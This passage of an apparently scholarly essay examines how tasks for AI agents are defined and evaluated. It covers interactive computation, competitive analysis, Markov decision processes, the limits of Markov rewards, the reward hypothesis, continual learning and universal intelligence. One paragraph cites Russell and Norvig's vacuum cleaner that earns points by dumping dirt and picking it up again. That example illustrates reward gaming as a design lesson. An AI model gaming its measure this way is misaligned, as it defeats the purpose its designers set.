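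Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann proposed a similar model, the interactive Turing machine. It receives one symbol at a time without end, and after each it either outputs a symbol or stays silent. It can't take back anything it has already output. Cabessa and Villa worked out what a deterministic system of this kind can do, whether or not a computer program drives it. Let u be the input received so far, and f(u) everything the system has output in response. Since the system is deterministic, there is only one possible f(u) for each u, so f is a function. It must also be monotone:

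if v begins with u, then f(v) begins with f(u),

because later input can add to the output but can't change what is already there.

For example, suppose a program reports after each bit whether the number of 1s so far is odd (1) or even (0). Then f(1) = 1, f(10) = 11 and f(101) = 110, and each output extends the one before. For any interactive Turing machine, an ordinary Turing machine can compute f.

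This also answers Wegner's formal argument that an endless input stream can't fit on a finite tape and that nobody can enumerate all such streams. Both claims are true, but the machine never has to respond to a complete endless stream. At any moment it has received finitely many symbols, and one finite program can handle whatever they are. Cabessa and Villa note that anyone can replay a finite exchange afterwards, with all the input supplied at the start, and get the same output. The replay has to come afterwards because the full input isn't known until then.

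An interactive machine can still compute more than a Turing machine if it gets outside help. *The Turing Machine Paradigm in Contemporary Computing*, by van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, models this help as "advice", which represents upgrades to a computer's hardware or software. The advice may depend on the time but not on the input, and its length may grow only moderately with time, so it can't include the answers to every pending question. It doesn't have to be computable. For example, the advice at step n could state whether the nth program on some list ever halts, which no Turing machine can work out in general. A machine with advice is therefore strictly more powerful, but the added power comes from the content of the advice, which an ordinary Turing machine could also use if it were written on its tape.

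Adding more machines doesn't extend what can be computed either. *Reactive Turing Machines* (Baeten, Luttik and van Tilburg, 2011) proved that a single machine can simulate several that communicate with one another. Interaction therefore adds no computing power of its own, so Wegner's critics are right if his claim is about which functions machines can compute.

### Paying for what nobody could know

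The claim about specification is stronger, and algorithm theory supports it. Albers (2003) observes in *Online algorithms* that traditional analysis assumes complete knowledge of the input, which is often unrealistic. An online algorithm must handle each request as it arrives, without knowing the later ones. Goldin, Smolka and Wegner included a chapter by Albers on the subject in *Interactive Computation*, a collection they edited to promote interaction as a new paradigm.

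*Online Algorithms* (Larsen, 2020) presents ski rental as the simplest example. Suppose skis cost $50 a day to rent and $500 to buy, and the skier doesn't know how long the season will last. Each morning the skier learns only that there is another day of skiing, and must then rent or buy. In hindsight, the best choice is to buy at once if the season lasts more than ten days and to rent throughout if it is shorter. If it lasts exactly ten days, both choices cost the same.

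Competitive analysis measures an algorithm against that hindsight. The competitive ratio works like the approximation ratio, except that OPT(I) is now the lowest possible cost when the whole input sequence I is known in advance. An algorithm is c-competitive if its cost never exceeds c · OPT(I) (the full definition also allows a fixed extra cost), and the smallest such c is its competitive ratio. For a skier who plans to buy skis on a particular day, the worst case is a season that ends that evening.

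| Plan | Cost if the season ends that day | Best cost in hindsight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on day 1 | $500 | $50 | 10 |
| Buy on day 5 | $700 | $250 | 2.8 |
| Buy on day 10 | $950 | $500 | 1.9 |
| Buy on day 20 | $1,450 | $500 | 2.9 |

Buying on day 10 is the best fixed plan, and the skier never pays more than 1.9 times the ideal cost. This guarantee for the whole plan is exact, but nobody can judge on day 3 whether renting that day is correct, because that depends on how long the season lasts. Renting is correct if the season lasts a week, but if it lasts a month, the skier should have bought on day 1.

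Online algorithms are compared with hindsight because an absolute measure of their performance is often meaningless, as *Randomized Algorithms* (1995) explains. Suppose a computer keeps k pages of data in fast memory and, whenever a program requests any other page, has to fetch it and throw one out. If the program uses k + 1 pages, an adversary can always request the missing one, so every deterministic rule for choosing which page to throw out fails on every request, and all the rules are equally bad by that measure. With hindsight, one could always throw out the page whose next use is furthest away and fail at most once in every k requests, so no deterministic rule can have a ratio below k. According to the MIT lecture notes *Online algorithms*, throwing out the page that has gone unused longest achieves k, while throwing out the least frequently used page, which sounds just as sensible,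 has no finite ratio.

These problems are simpler than booking a flight in that their inputs can be fixed in advance. The skier's choices don't affect the length of the season, and even the adversary can write its requests beforehand if it knows the rule. An analyst can therefore give the same sequence to an algorithm with hindsight. But two agents that click differently on a website see different pages. A recording of one agent's visit doesn't show what another choice would have led to, so an evaluator needs the website or a good model of it.

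### A table with 2,046 rows

What Cabessa and Villa proved about interactive systems applies to an agent's policy. A deterministic policy π is a function from histories to actions. Its earlier actions follow from its earlier observations, so the observations alone are enough:

aₜ = π(o₁, o₂, …, oₜ),

where oₜ is the observation at step t and aₜ is the action the agent then takes.

Suppose the only possible observations are "price up" and "price down", and the agent acts ten times. There are two possible histories at the first step, four at the second and 1,024 at the tenth, so the total is 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰ = 2,046. A table that lists an action for each history describes the policy completely, and a single trial uses ten of its rows. If a website could show any of 1,000 pages at each step, the table would need about 10³⁰ rows, so it would still exist mathematically, but nobody could write it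 out.

A reader commenting on Fortnow's 2006 post made a similar point about cross-examination. A lawyer could write every question in advance, but only as a tree with a follow-up for each possible answer. To ask 20 yes-or-no questions, the lawyer would have to prepare 1,048,575. The reader concluded that nobody should call this equivalent to asking questions and listening to the answers.

A system that makes random choices can still be described as a mapping. In *Basic interactive algorithms*, Gurevich (2025) treats an algorithm that makes random choices as a deterministic one that gets its coin tosses from the environment. Likewise, when a language model picks its words partly at random, its output is a function of its history and the random numbers it draws.

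So a policy is a mapping. But the old definition of a task also specified which outputs were correct for each input, and the correct entry in one row of this table can depend on the entries in other rows. Suppose a flight costs $200 on Monday and is equally likely to cost $150 or $300 on Tuesday. The traveller can also take the train for $220. If the policy's Tuesday entries are to buy the flight at either price, waiting costs $225 on average, so "wait" is a bad entry for Monday. If the entry for $300 is to take the train instead, waiting costs only $185 on average, so "wait" is a good entry.

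The entry also depends on the environment and the performance measure. If the chance of the lower price is only 20%, waiting costs at least $206 on average, whatever the Tuesday rows contain. A traveller who wants to minimise the highest possible cost rather than the average should buy on Monday, because waiting could end in a $220 train fare.

One could call an entry correct if it belongs to the best policy, but the environment and the measure have to be specified first, because they determine which actions are correct. When both are known, the definition is reasonable, and there are methods for calculating the best action in Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of such tasks. For a live website, nobody has a complete description of the environment. The notes from the University of Edinburgh accept this part of Wegner's idea and describe it as interesting to think about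 systems that people can't fully model because of how those systems interact with their environment.

Listing acceptable transcripts instead of actions wouldn't solve the problem. Baeten and colleagues explain that comparing interactive systems by their inputs and outputs, or by the sequences they can produce, leaves out the points where choices are made. Suppose one booking assistant lets the traveller choose between a window and an aisle seat, while another picks one of the two at random and offers only that. If the transcript records just the request and the seat booked, both assistants can produce the same set of transcripts. But a traveller who wants a window seat will always get one from the first assistant and only sometimes from the second.

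One can also treat a whole policy as a single output. The input is then a description of the environment and the measure, and the correct outputs are all the policies that score well enough. This is a search problem in the classical sense, and it is the problem the agent's designer faces. But checking whether a policy scores well enough requires running it in the environment or working out what would happen there.

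Evaluation therefore needs only the claim about specification. Even if Fortnow and Aaronson are right that interaction adds no computing power, and the booking agent can be regarded as a function that a Turing machine could compute, the evaluator still has no answer key for the agent's clicks. The evaluator can instead specify the environment in which the agent acts and a rule for scoring what happens there.

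## How do agent-based and reinforcement learning approaches define a task?

In their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig begin with the same table, which lists an action for every history of observations, and ask how to fill it in correctly. Their chapter *Intelligent Agents* judges the entries by their consequences. An agent's actions take its environment through a sequence of states, and a performance measure rates that sequence. An entry is good if it leads to highly rated sequences, so nobody has to mark each entry separately.

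### The task environment

Russell and Norvig call the problem an agent has to solve its task environment, which a designer specifies by naming four things. The first column below follows their example of an automated taxi, and the second applies the same scheme to the booking agent.

| | Automated taxi | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Performance measure | Safe, fast, legal, comfortable trips and high profits | The right flight reserved at the lowest price |
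| Environment | Roads, other traffic, pedestrians, customers | The website and its reservation database |
| Actuators (what the agent acts with) | Steering, accelerator, brake, horn, display | Clicks and typing |
| Sensors (what it observes with) | Cameras, sonar, speedometer, GPS | The page on the screen |

Some of the taxi's goals conflict. A faster trip may be less safe, for example, so the measure isn't complete until someone decides how much safety to give up to save a minute.

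The performance measure applies to the state of the environment, because an agent scored on its own opinion of its work could get a perfect score by deluding itself. Russell and Norvig also advise designers to measure the result they want rather than the behaviour they expect to produce it. A vacuum cleaner that earns points for picking up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and picking it up again, so they would instead award a point for each clean square at each time step. This measure may still not distinguish a machine that always does a mediocre job from one that cleans energetically and then takes long breaks, because both can have the same average.

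An agent that does well under one performance measure can do badly under another. Suppose a vacuum cleaner has two squares to clean. It cleans the square it is on if that square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other. If it scores one point per clean square per step, no agent has a higher expected score. But if each move also subtracts a point, then once both squares are clean it scores only one point per step by moving back and forth, when it could score two by staying still.

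Input-output tasks are a special case of this scheme. A robot that accepts or rejects parts on a conveyor belt gets one observation, takes one action and moves on to the next part, which its decision hasn't affected. Russell and Norvig call such environments "episodic", although in most of the literature on learning agents an episode is a whole trial with many actions. They call an environment "sequential" if a decision can affect later ones. The same job can be either. Medical diagnosis, for example, is episodic if the task is to name a disease from a list of symptoms, and sequential if it includes ordering tests and watching how the patient responds.

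### Markov decision processes

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Its standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define by six parts:

- a set S of states;
- a set A of actions;
- a transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action;
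- a distribution μ₀ from which the starting state comes;
- a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each state;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

"Markov" means that the current state contains all the information from the agent's history that is relevant to what happens next.

The return is the total reward from a trial, with later rewards counted for less:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

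The value of a policy is its expected return, J(π) = E[G], and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. The transition function and the starting distribution describe the environment, and the reward function and the discount factor make up the performance measure.

Some trials have a fixed limit on the number of steps, and others have no end. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the two as separate forms of the model. Discounting keeps the return finite in an endless trial. For example, if no reward exceeds 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the return can't exceed 10.

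The Markov assumption makes the table of actions much smaller. Skalse and Abate point out that, under this assumption, there is always a policy that achieves the highest possible expected return by looking only at the current state. In the earlier example of an agent that sees prices go up or down ten times, the table had 2,046 rows, but it would need only two if the latest price movement were the whole state.

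### Two roads for a parcel

Suppose an agent has to deliver a parcel by one of two roads. On the short road, the parcel arrives in one hour with probability 0.8 and otherwise never arrives. On the long road, it always arrives in three hours. The agent receives a reward of 1 on delivery, discounted by a factor of γ per hour. The expected return is 0.8γ for the short road and γ³ for the long one.

| Discount per hour | Short road | Long road | Better choice |
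|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.729 | Long |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.512 | Short |

The two roads are equally good when γ² = 0.8, or γ ≈ 0.894. The roads, the van and the parcel are the same in every row. Which road is better depends on how much the customer minds waiting, and someone has to put a number on that before we can choose. The choice could also change with a different kind of measure. The long road is better if we measure the share of parcels that arrive (100% against 80%), but the short road is better if we measure the share that arrive within two hours (80% against 0%).

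One trip is weak evidence of which policy is better. With γ = 0.9, a successful trip on the short road has a return of 0.9, compared with 0.729 for the long road. If an evaluator tries each road once, the short road therefore has a four in five chance of producing the higher return, even though its expected return is 0.009 lower. The evaluator would need thousands of trips to detect that gap.

A failure is no better as evidence of whether an agent chose well. With γ = 0.8, the driver is right to take the short road, even on days when the parcel is lost. Russell and Norvig define a rational agent as one that always picks the action with the highest expected performance, given what it has observed and what it knew beforehand. Their example is a man who crosses an empty street in Paris to greet a friend and is crushed by a door that has fallen off an airliner. His decision to cross was still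 rational. An agent could meet a specification that required it to choose whatever turns out best only if it could foresee the outcomes.

### When the agent can't see the state

The short road's 80% could come from a ford that is flooded one day in five, when any van that drives in gets stuck for good. Whether the ford is flooded today is then part of the state. If the driver can't tell from the depot, the task is a partially observable Markov decision process. This adds to the model a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state, and the agent receives an observation instead of the state.

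The agent then has to act on what it believes. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes policies for such cases that take a probability distribution over the possible states as input. Let b be the driver's probability that the ford is passable. With γ = 0.9, the short road is worth 0.9b, so it is worth more than the long road's 0.729 when b is above 0.81. Without news, b is 0.8 and the driver should take the long road. A radio report of dry weather might raise b to 0.95, which would make the short road better.

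A driver who could see the ford from the depot would take the short road on the four days in five when it is open and the long road otherwise. The expected return would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.729, or about 0.866. A score of 0.729 is therefore rather poor for this driver, although it is the best possible for one who can't see the ford, even with the same roads and the same measure. This is a good reason to include sensors in the definition of a task.

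### Points as the measure

Someone had to invent the reward for the parcel, but video games already have one in their points. In 2013 Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling published the Arcade Learning Environment, a platform that lets a program play Atari games, and it became one of the field's common benchmarks. Each game is an environment, one full game is a trial, and the points are the reward. A researcher can run the same learning program on many games and report a score for each, which tests whether the method works in environments that its designer didn't build it for. DeepMind's system DQN became famous for achieving scores comparable to a human player's on these games.

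Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, describe the evaluation routine for benchmarks of this type. Training first produces a finished policy. The researcher then tests the policy over many episodes and averages the returns. This average is a fair estimate of expected return because every game restarts from the beginning, so the episodes are independent samples. Because the routine is convenient, researchers also impose it elsewhere. For example, they often cut Minecraft into episodes, although the game has no natural end.

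A parcel company may want parcels to arrive soon and seldom get lost, and the reward of 1 and the discount of 0.9 are someone's attempt to express those goals in numbers. The difference between the reward and the task is easier to miss in an Atari game, which already provides a score that the player is supposed to increase.

### Is the reward the task?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives. This is known as the reward hypothesis. If it is correct, a designer can write any task as a reward function without leaving out part of the goal.

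*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea by separating two questions. In its example, a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to do something must first decide what the task is and then find a signal that conveys it to Bob. The paper treats reward as an answer to the second question only. Alice may know exactly what she wants and still find that no reward function conveys it.

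They propose three ways of defining the task itself:

- A set of acceptable policies. Alice divides the deterministic policies (those that always choose the same action in the same state) into good and bad.
- An ordering of policies. Alice ranks some policies above others, for example as great, good or to be avoided, and may leave some pairs unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories. Alice ranks sequences of states and actions of a given length. She might want Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point in under twenty.

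The usual definition of a task as finding the best policy leaves out distinctions that the person setting the task may care about. In a grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another, "reach the goal as fast as possible" doesn't distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never moves, since neither reaches the goal. An ordering of policies can rank the agent that never moves above the one that walks into the fire.

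Ordering trajectories is also different from ordering policies. In the parcel example, both discount factors give delivery after one hour a higher return than delivery after three, and delivery after three a higher return than no delivery. The ranking of trips is the same under both, but the best road is different. Knowing only that a customer prefers earlier delivery, and late delivery to none, is therefore not enough to choose the road.

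Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words of a language and preferences to what the words mean. A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own, and two reward functions express the same goal if they rank the agent's possible behaviours in the same order. In the parcel example, multiplying the reward by 100 would change the returns but not the task.

### A task that no reward expresses

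Some sets of acceptable policies can't be expressed as rewards. Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove this with an environment that has two states and two actions. For example, an agent might book an outbound flight in state s₀ and a return flight in state s₁, choosing a morning flight (a₁) or a night flight (a₂) in each. Either choice in s₀ leads to s₁. The four deterministic policies are π₁₁, π₁₂, π₂₁ and π₂₂, where π₁₂ means a morning flight out and a night flight back.

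The traveller accepts anything except two night flights, so π₁₁, π₁₂ and π₂₁ are acceptable and π₂₂ is not. Abel and colleagues' first criterion requires a reward under which all the acceptable policies are optimal, and therefore equal in value, and every other policy is worse.

Let x₁ and x₂ be what the two actions in s₀ add to the return, and y₁ and y₂ what the two actions in s₁ add, with any discount included. The reward can depend only on the current state and action, so the value of each policy is a plain sum:

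V(πᵢⱼ) = xᵢ + yⱼ.

Now make the three acceptable policies equal.

- V(π₁₁) = V(π₁₂) means x₁ + y₁ = x₁ + y₂, so y₁ = y₂.
- V(π₁₁) = V(π₂₁) means x₁ + y₁ = x₂ + y₁, so x₁ = x₂.
- Therefore V(π₂₂) = x₂ + y₂ = x₁ + y₁ = V(π₁₁).

The unacceptable policy scores the same as the others, because if a night flight carries no penalty on the way out and none on the way back, two night flights cannot carry one either.

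### Allowing a range

Abel and colleagues' weaker range criterion solves this case. It allows acceptable policies to differ in value, provided that each is within some tolerance ε of the maximum and that every unacceptable policy has a lower value than all of them. With a reward of 1 for each morning flight, 0 for each night flight and no discounting, the values are as follows.

| Policy | Flights | Value | Acceptable? |
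|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₁ | Morning, morning | 2 | Yes |
| π₁₂ | Morning, night | 1 | Yes |
| π₂₁ | Night, morning | 1 | Yes |
| π₂₂ | Night, night | 0 | No |

A tolerance of ε = 1 separates the acceptable policies from the unacceptable one. The reward also ranks two morning flights above one, a preference the traveller never expressed. This does no harm if the evaluator only checks whether an agent is within the tolerance, but it would distort a leaderboard that ranked agents by average reward.

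Abel and colleagues start with the set of acceptable policies and look for a reward and a tolerance to match. Evaluators more often fix a measure and a tolerance first, then accept any policy whose expected score is within that tolerance of the maximum. In the parcel example with γ = 0.9, both roads are acceptable at a tolerance of 0.01, but only the long one is at 0.005.

Even under the range criterion, some tasks can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the traveller wants exactly one morning flight and one night flight, in either order. The acceptable policies are then π₁₂ and π₂₁. Their values add up to x₁ + y₂ + x₂ + y₁, and so do the values of the two unacceptable policies. If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, their total would be higher too. The totals are equal, so no such reward can rank both acceptable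 policies above the other two, whatever the tolerance.

These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues generated small environments, mostly with four states and three actions (81 deterministic policies), and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward. The share of sets with a matching reward was clearly larger under the range criterion, and it fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

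When the environment is fully known, an efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. It expresses each requirement that one policy outperform another as a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, then solves all the inequalities together. But Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward that works in all of them.

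### Rewards without memory

Skalse and Abate discuss a task that sounds even simpler, always going in the same direction. On a grid, four policies do this: always left, always right, always up and always down. If a reward made all four optimal, every direction would be a best action in every square. Any agent that picks a best action in each square is optimal, so an agent that changes direction between squares, or wanders at random, would score as well as one that keeps going straight.

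The same argument shows that no such reward can make a random policy the only optimal one. In rock, paper, scissors, it may be important to play each move a third of the time, but if all three moves are optimal, always playing rock is optimal too.

All these failures occur because the reward depends only on the current state and action. If the state of the grid also included the agent's last move, a reward could penalise turning. If the state before the return booking recorded when the outbound flight left, a reward could favour the opposite choice. Abel and colleagues showed in later work that enlarging the state in this way deals with the two-flight example. But it also makes the state space larger, and if the state has to record the whole history, the state space approaches the size of the enormous table that the Markov assumption was meant to avoid.

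An evaluator who only wants to score an agent does not have to define success as a sum of separate rewards. Russell and Norvig's performance measure rates a whole sequence of states. For example, a grader with the full transcript can check that one flight is in the morning and the other at night. The restriction to summed rewards matters mainly to people who train agents, because standard learning algorithms rely on rewards that arrive step by step.

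Some tasks are hard to express as rewards for other reasons. One of Skalse and Abate's examples is the instruction that an agent should always be *able* to return to where it started. The agent may never need to go back, so its behavior alone isn't enough to judge whether it followed the instruction. For any one environment, a designer could list all the places from which return is possible and reward the agent for staying among them. But no single reward function works in every environment, and making the list requires the kind of detailed map that a learning agent is supposed to do without. Wang's "goal loss", in which a booking agent spends the whole budget on the wrong ticket, also depends on what remains possible.

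### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to find exactly when the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a preference between histories, or between gambles over histories, since neither the agent nor the environment need be predictable. Their five axioms are:

1. Completeness. For any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent. "I can't compare them" isn't allowed.
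2. Transitivity. If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence. If A is at least as good as B, then a gamble between A and some third prospect C is at least as good as the same gamble between B and C, and the reverse also holds.
4. Continuity. If B lies between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the step.

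The first four axioms are the classical ones of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The parcel example illustrates continuity, since with γ = 0.9 an 81% chance of delivery in one hour is exactly as good as certain delivery in three. It also illustrates the fifth axiom. If the driver has to wait an hour before setting off, the roads are worth 0.648 and 0.6561, so the gap shrinks from 0.009 to 0.0081 but the order stays the same.

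The theorem states that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some reward function r and discount function γ represent it, with the utility of a history built up one step at a time:

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where t · h is the history h with the step t put in front. The first four axioms are enough for a utility over whole histories, and so for a reward that may depend on everything that has happened. The fifth lets the reward forget the past.

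The traveller who wants one morning and one night flight violates the fifth axiom, because they prefer a night flight back after a morning flight out, and a morning flight back after a night flight out. The axiom allows a first step to weaken or eliminate a later preference, but not to reverse it.

Independence is a more serious restriction in practice, because any hard limit on risk can violate it. Suppose the parcel company wants the highest return with γ = 0.8, on condition that at least 90% of parcels arrive. The short road breaks the condition, so the company prefers the long road. Now suppose it must choose between two plans that depend on a coin toss. The first plan takes the long road on either result, for a return of 0.512. The second takes the short road on heads and the long road on tails, for a return of 0.576. Exactly 90% of parcels arrive under the second plan, so it meets the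 condition and the company prefers it. Mixing each road with the same alternative, the long road, has reversed the company's preference, which violates independence.

No reward on individual deliveries can make that coin toss the best policy. Its expected reward is the average of the expected rewards of the two roads, which can't exceed the larger of the two. Adding a weighted penalty for lost parcels doesn't change this. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that when a task combines several rewards, a single reward can reproduce its ranking of policies only if the combination is a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes tasks that set minimum standards, impose strict priorities or maximise the worst of several scores.

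On Bowling and colleagues' reading, the reward hypothesis is true of exactly those goals that satisfy the five axioms. Whether this defends the hypothesis depends on whether one thinks a goal that violates an axiom is a real goal or a confused one. Violations of completeness and independence seem hard to call confused, since a company that insists on 90% delivery, for example, knows what it wants.

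### Tasks that don't end

Everything so far assumes that there is a solution to find, such as a best or at least acceptable policy, and that the agent has finished learning once it finds one. For example, researchers expect an agent to play Go or an Atari game many times, reach good play and stay there. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object to this assumption, which is the second dogma in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. They propose to treat learning also as adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving for as long as it acts. The first dogma is the field's habit of modelling environments in detail without a standard model of an agent, and the third is the reward hypothesis, which they want researchers to treat with more care.

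Suppose the short road in the parcel driver example works 95% of the time, so that with γ = 0.9 it is worth 0.855, clearly more than the long road. An agent learns this, passes its test and goes into service with a fixed policy. Then a landslide cuts the short road's chance of working to 50% and its value to 0.45, but the agent keeps taking it. The test score was accurate at the time, but the test could not reward an agent that would notice the landslide.

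One could keep the old definition of a task by including the condition of the road in the state. If the agent can work out that condition from recent trips, the best policy already responds to landslides. This works when the designer can foresee the kinds of change that may occur, but the critics have in mind environments where nobody can. Bowling and Elelimy cite the "big world hypothesis", according to which the real world is so much richer than any agent's picture of it that it will always seem to change unpredictably. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning systems should keep learning, adds that such systems can seldom reset the world or revisit earlier states, though the standard model usually assumes they can. It adopts a definition by which a problem calls for continual learning if the best agents for it never stop learning.

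*Three Dogmas* asks how to evaluate an agent when there is no solution to reach, and leaves the question open. Bowling and Elelimy offer an answer that they call hindsight rationality. It takes each situation that the agent actually got into and asks how much better some other policy would have done from there on. The average shortfall is the agent's regret about that policy:

regret(π) = average over times t of [expected return from t under π − expected return from t under the agent's own behaviour].

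An agent passes if its regret relative to every policy on a chosen list shrinks towards zero, or below it, over time. Suppose the landslide happens halfway through 100 deliveries. Always taking the short road averages 0.653 per delivery, and always taking the long road averages 0.729. An agent that sticks to the short road has a regret of about 0.077 relative to the long one. An agent that switches after ten bad days averages 0.764, so its regret is negative relative to both roads. Calculating regret requires no assumption about when landslides happen.

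Bowling and Elelimy concede that this measure can't rank agents, because agents that act differently get into different situations and the measure compares each one only with what was possible in its own. A driver who gets the only van permanently stuck on the first morning has almost no regret in the long run, because no policy could have delivered anything on later days. They admit that leaderboards may still have to use expected return. An evaluator can therefore use their measure to judge whether an agent makes good use of its circumstances, but not whether it should have avoided them.

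In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, a reply from outside the field, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) object that *Three Dogmas* recommends adaptation without defining it. They take a definition from research on artificial evolution, in which adaptation combines a process that improves performance on a known objective with one that has no objective, generates variety and keeps anything that meets a minimal condition such as survival. They argue that an organism's needs work in a similar way. An animal has to keep its temperature and acidity within limits it can survive, but gains nothing by maximising either. Such limits can violate independence, as the 90% rule does, and species in different niches violate completeness, since grass can't be ranked against grasshoppers.

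Survival alone is too weak to be much use as a standard for judging AI systems, because a booking agent can stay in operation without booking anything. But the idea of a minimal condition applies well to AI tasks. Many people who set a task want a result that is good enough on several criteria at once, and a minimum score on each describes that better than a total to be maximised.

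## Can one definition of a task serve to compare very different systems?

A booking agent, a chess program and a dolphin in a psychology experiment can each have a measure of success and a minimum score on it. Comparing each one's score with its minimum shows whether it is good enough at its own task, but not which of the three is the most capable or whether success at one task is evidence of success at another. Researchers have looked for a definition of a task that covers all such cases and puts the results on a common scale, so that they can answer those questions.

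### All environments at once

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then formalizes each part of that definition. As in reinforcement learning, the agent sends actions and receives observations and rewards. Because the rewards come from the environment, describing the environment also describes the goal. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two coins will show and wins both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, but an agent that might face biased coins has to keep track of the results and adapt.

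The "wide range" consists of every environment that a computer program can simulate, provided that the total reward can't exceed 1. An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all these environments and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies μ on a chosen computer, the reference machine. The formula is a weighted sum of the kind evaluators use for a benchmark, except that this benchmark contains everything.

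The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every additional bit needed to specify the environment. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit one has a weight of about one in a million. A perfect score in the 20-bit environment therefore adds slightly less to Υ than an improvement of 0.001 in the 10-bit one.

The weights have to be unequal, because infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight. Hernández-Orallo also discusses the "no free lunch" theorems, by which no method beats any other on average if, roughly speaking, every problem is as likely as its opposite. Ranking agents across all possible tasks therefore requires a view about which tasks count for more. Legg and Hutter base their weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the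 formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. An agent that expects simple patterns does well in simple environments, which have the largest weights.

Here, an environment's complexity doesn't determine its difficulty. An environment with thousands of interacting parts could still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, which would make every policy optimal.

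Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because chess is only one environment and not an especially simple one. If chess took 2,000 bits to specify, its weight in the score would be about 10^(−602). *Universal Intelligence* ranks Deep Blue below a basic learning program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation, because that program can exploit regularities in many simple environments.

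Skill at chess hardly counts under this weighting, which fits the common view that Deep Blue is narrow. But a booking website is presumably more complex than chess, so skill at booking flights hardly counts either. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine the score almost completely, although almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

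Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, either. To be sure of K, one would have to rule out every shorter program, but there is no general way to tell whether a program still running will ever finish. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) worked on a practical substitute. *Universal Intelligence* had suggested generating environment programs at random, running the agent in each and weighting its scores by program length. The results then depend on the programming language. According to *Towards Flexible Task Environments for Comprehensive Evaluation of Artificial Intelligent Systems*, by Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, the language Legg and Veness used closely resembles the operations of a Turing machine and can't easily produce complex, structured environments.

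The choice of reference machine causes a similar problem for the exact definition. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two, so K is fairly robust. But K is an exponent in the formula for Υ, so a 10-bit difference can change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

Suppose that on some machine the one-bit program "1" specifies an environment that gives the full reward if the agent's first action is "up" and none if it is "down". The machine can also run every ordinary program, but only with ten zeros in front. The up-or-down environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have a weight of less than 1/1,000. An agent that always chooses "up" scores at least 0.5, while even the best learner scores less than 0.001 if its first action is "down".

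Leike and Hutter (2015) use constructions of this sort in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* to prove that any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. They also prove that AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another.

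Legg and Hutter had foreseen part of this problem. They suggested allowing only simple reference machines and expected that the choice among these would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but report that no attempt to define a natural one has succeeded. Requiring that the machine run another machine's programs with little added length doesn't help much, because ten extra zeros already meet that requirement and someone still has to choose the other machine. So universal intelligence provides a common scale only for people who have agreed on a machine, much as a benchmark does for people who have agreed on its tasks.

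### Reaction times and dolphins

Hernández-Orallo wanted a definition that would also cover the tests psychologists give to people and animals. In a response-time test, the subject waits for a signal and then presses the left or right button, depending on the signal. Such a test fits badly into a Markov decision process, in which the agent and the environment take turns. An evaluator can divide time into short steps and have the agent choose "do nothing" in most of them, but then the computation attributed to the agent depends on the length of the steps. A ten-second wait takes 100 decisions if a step is a tenth of a second and 10,000 if it is a millisecond.

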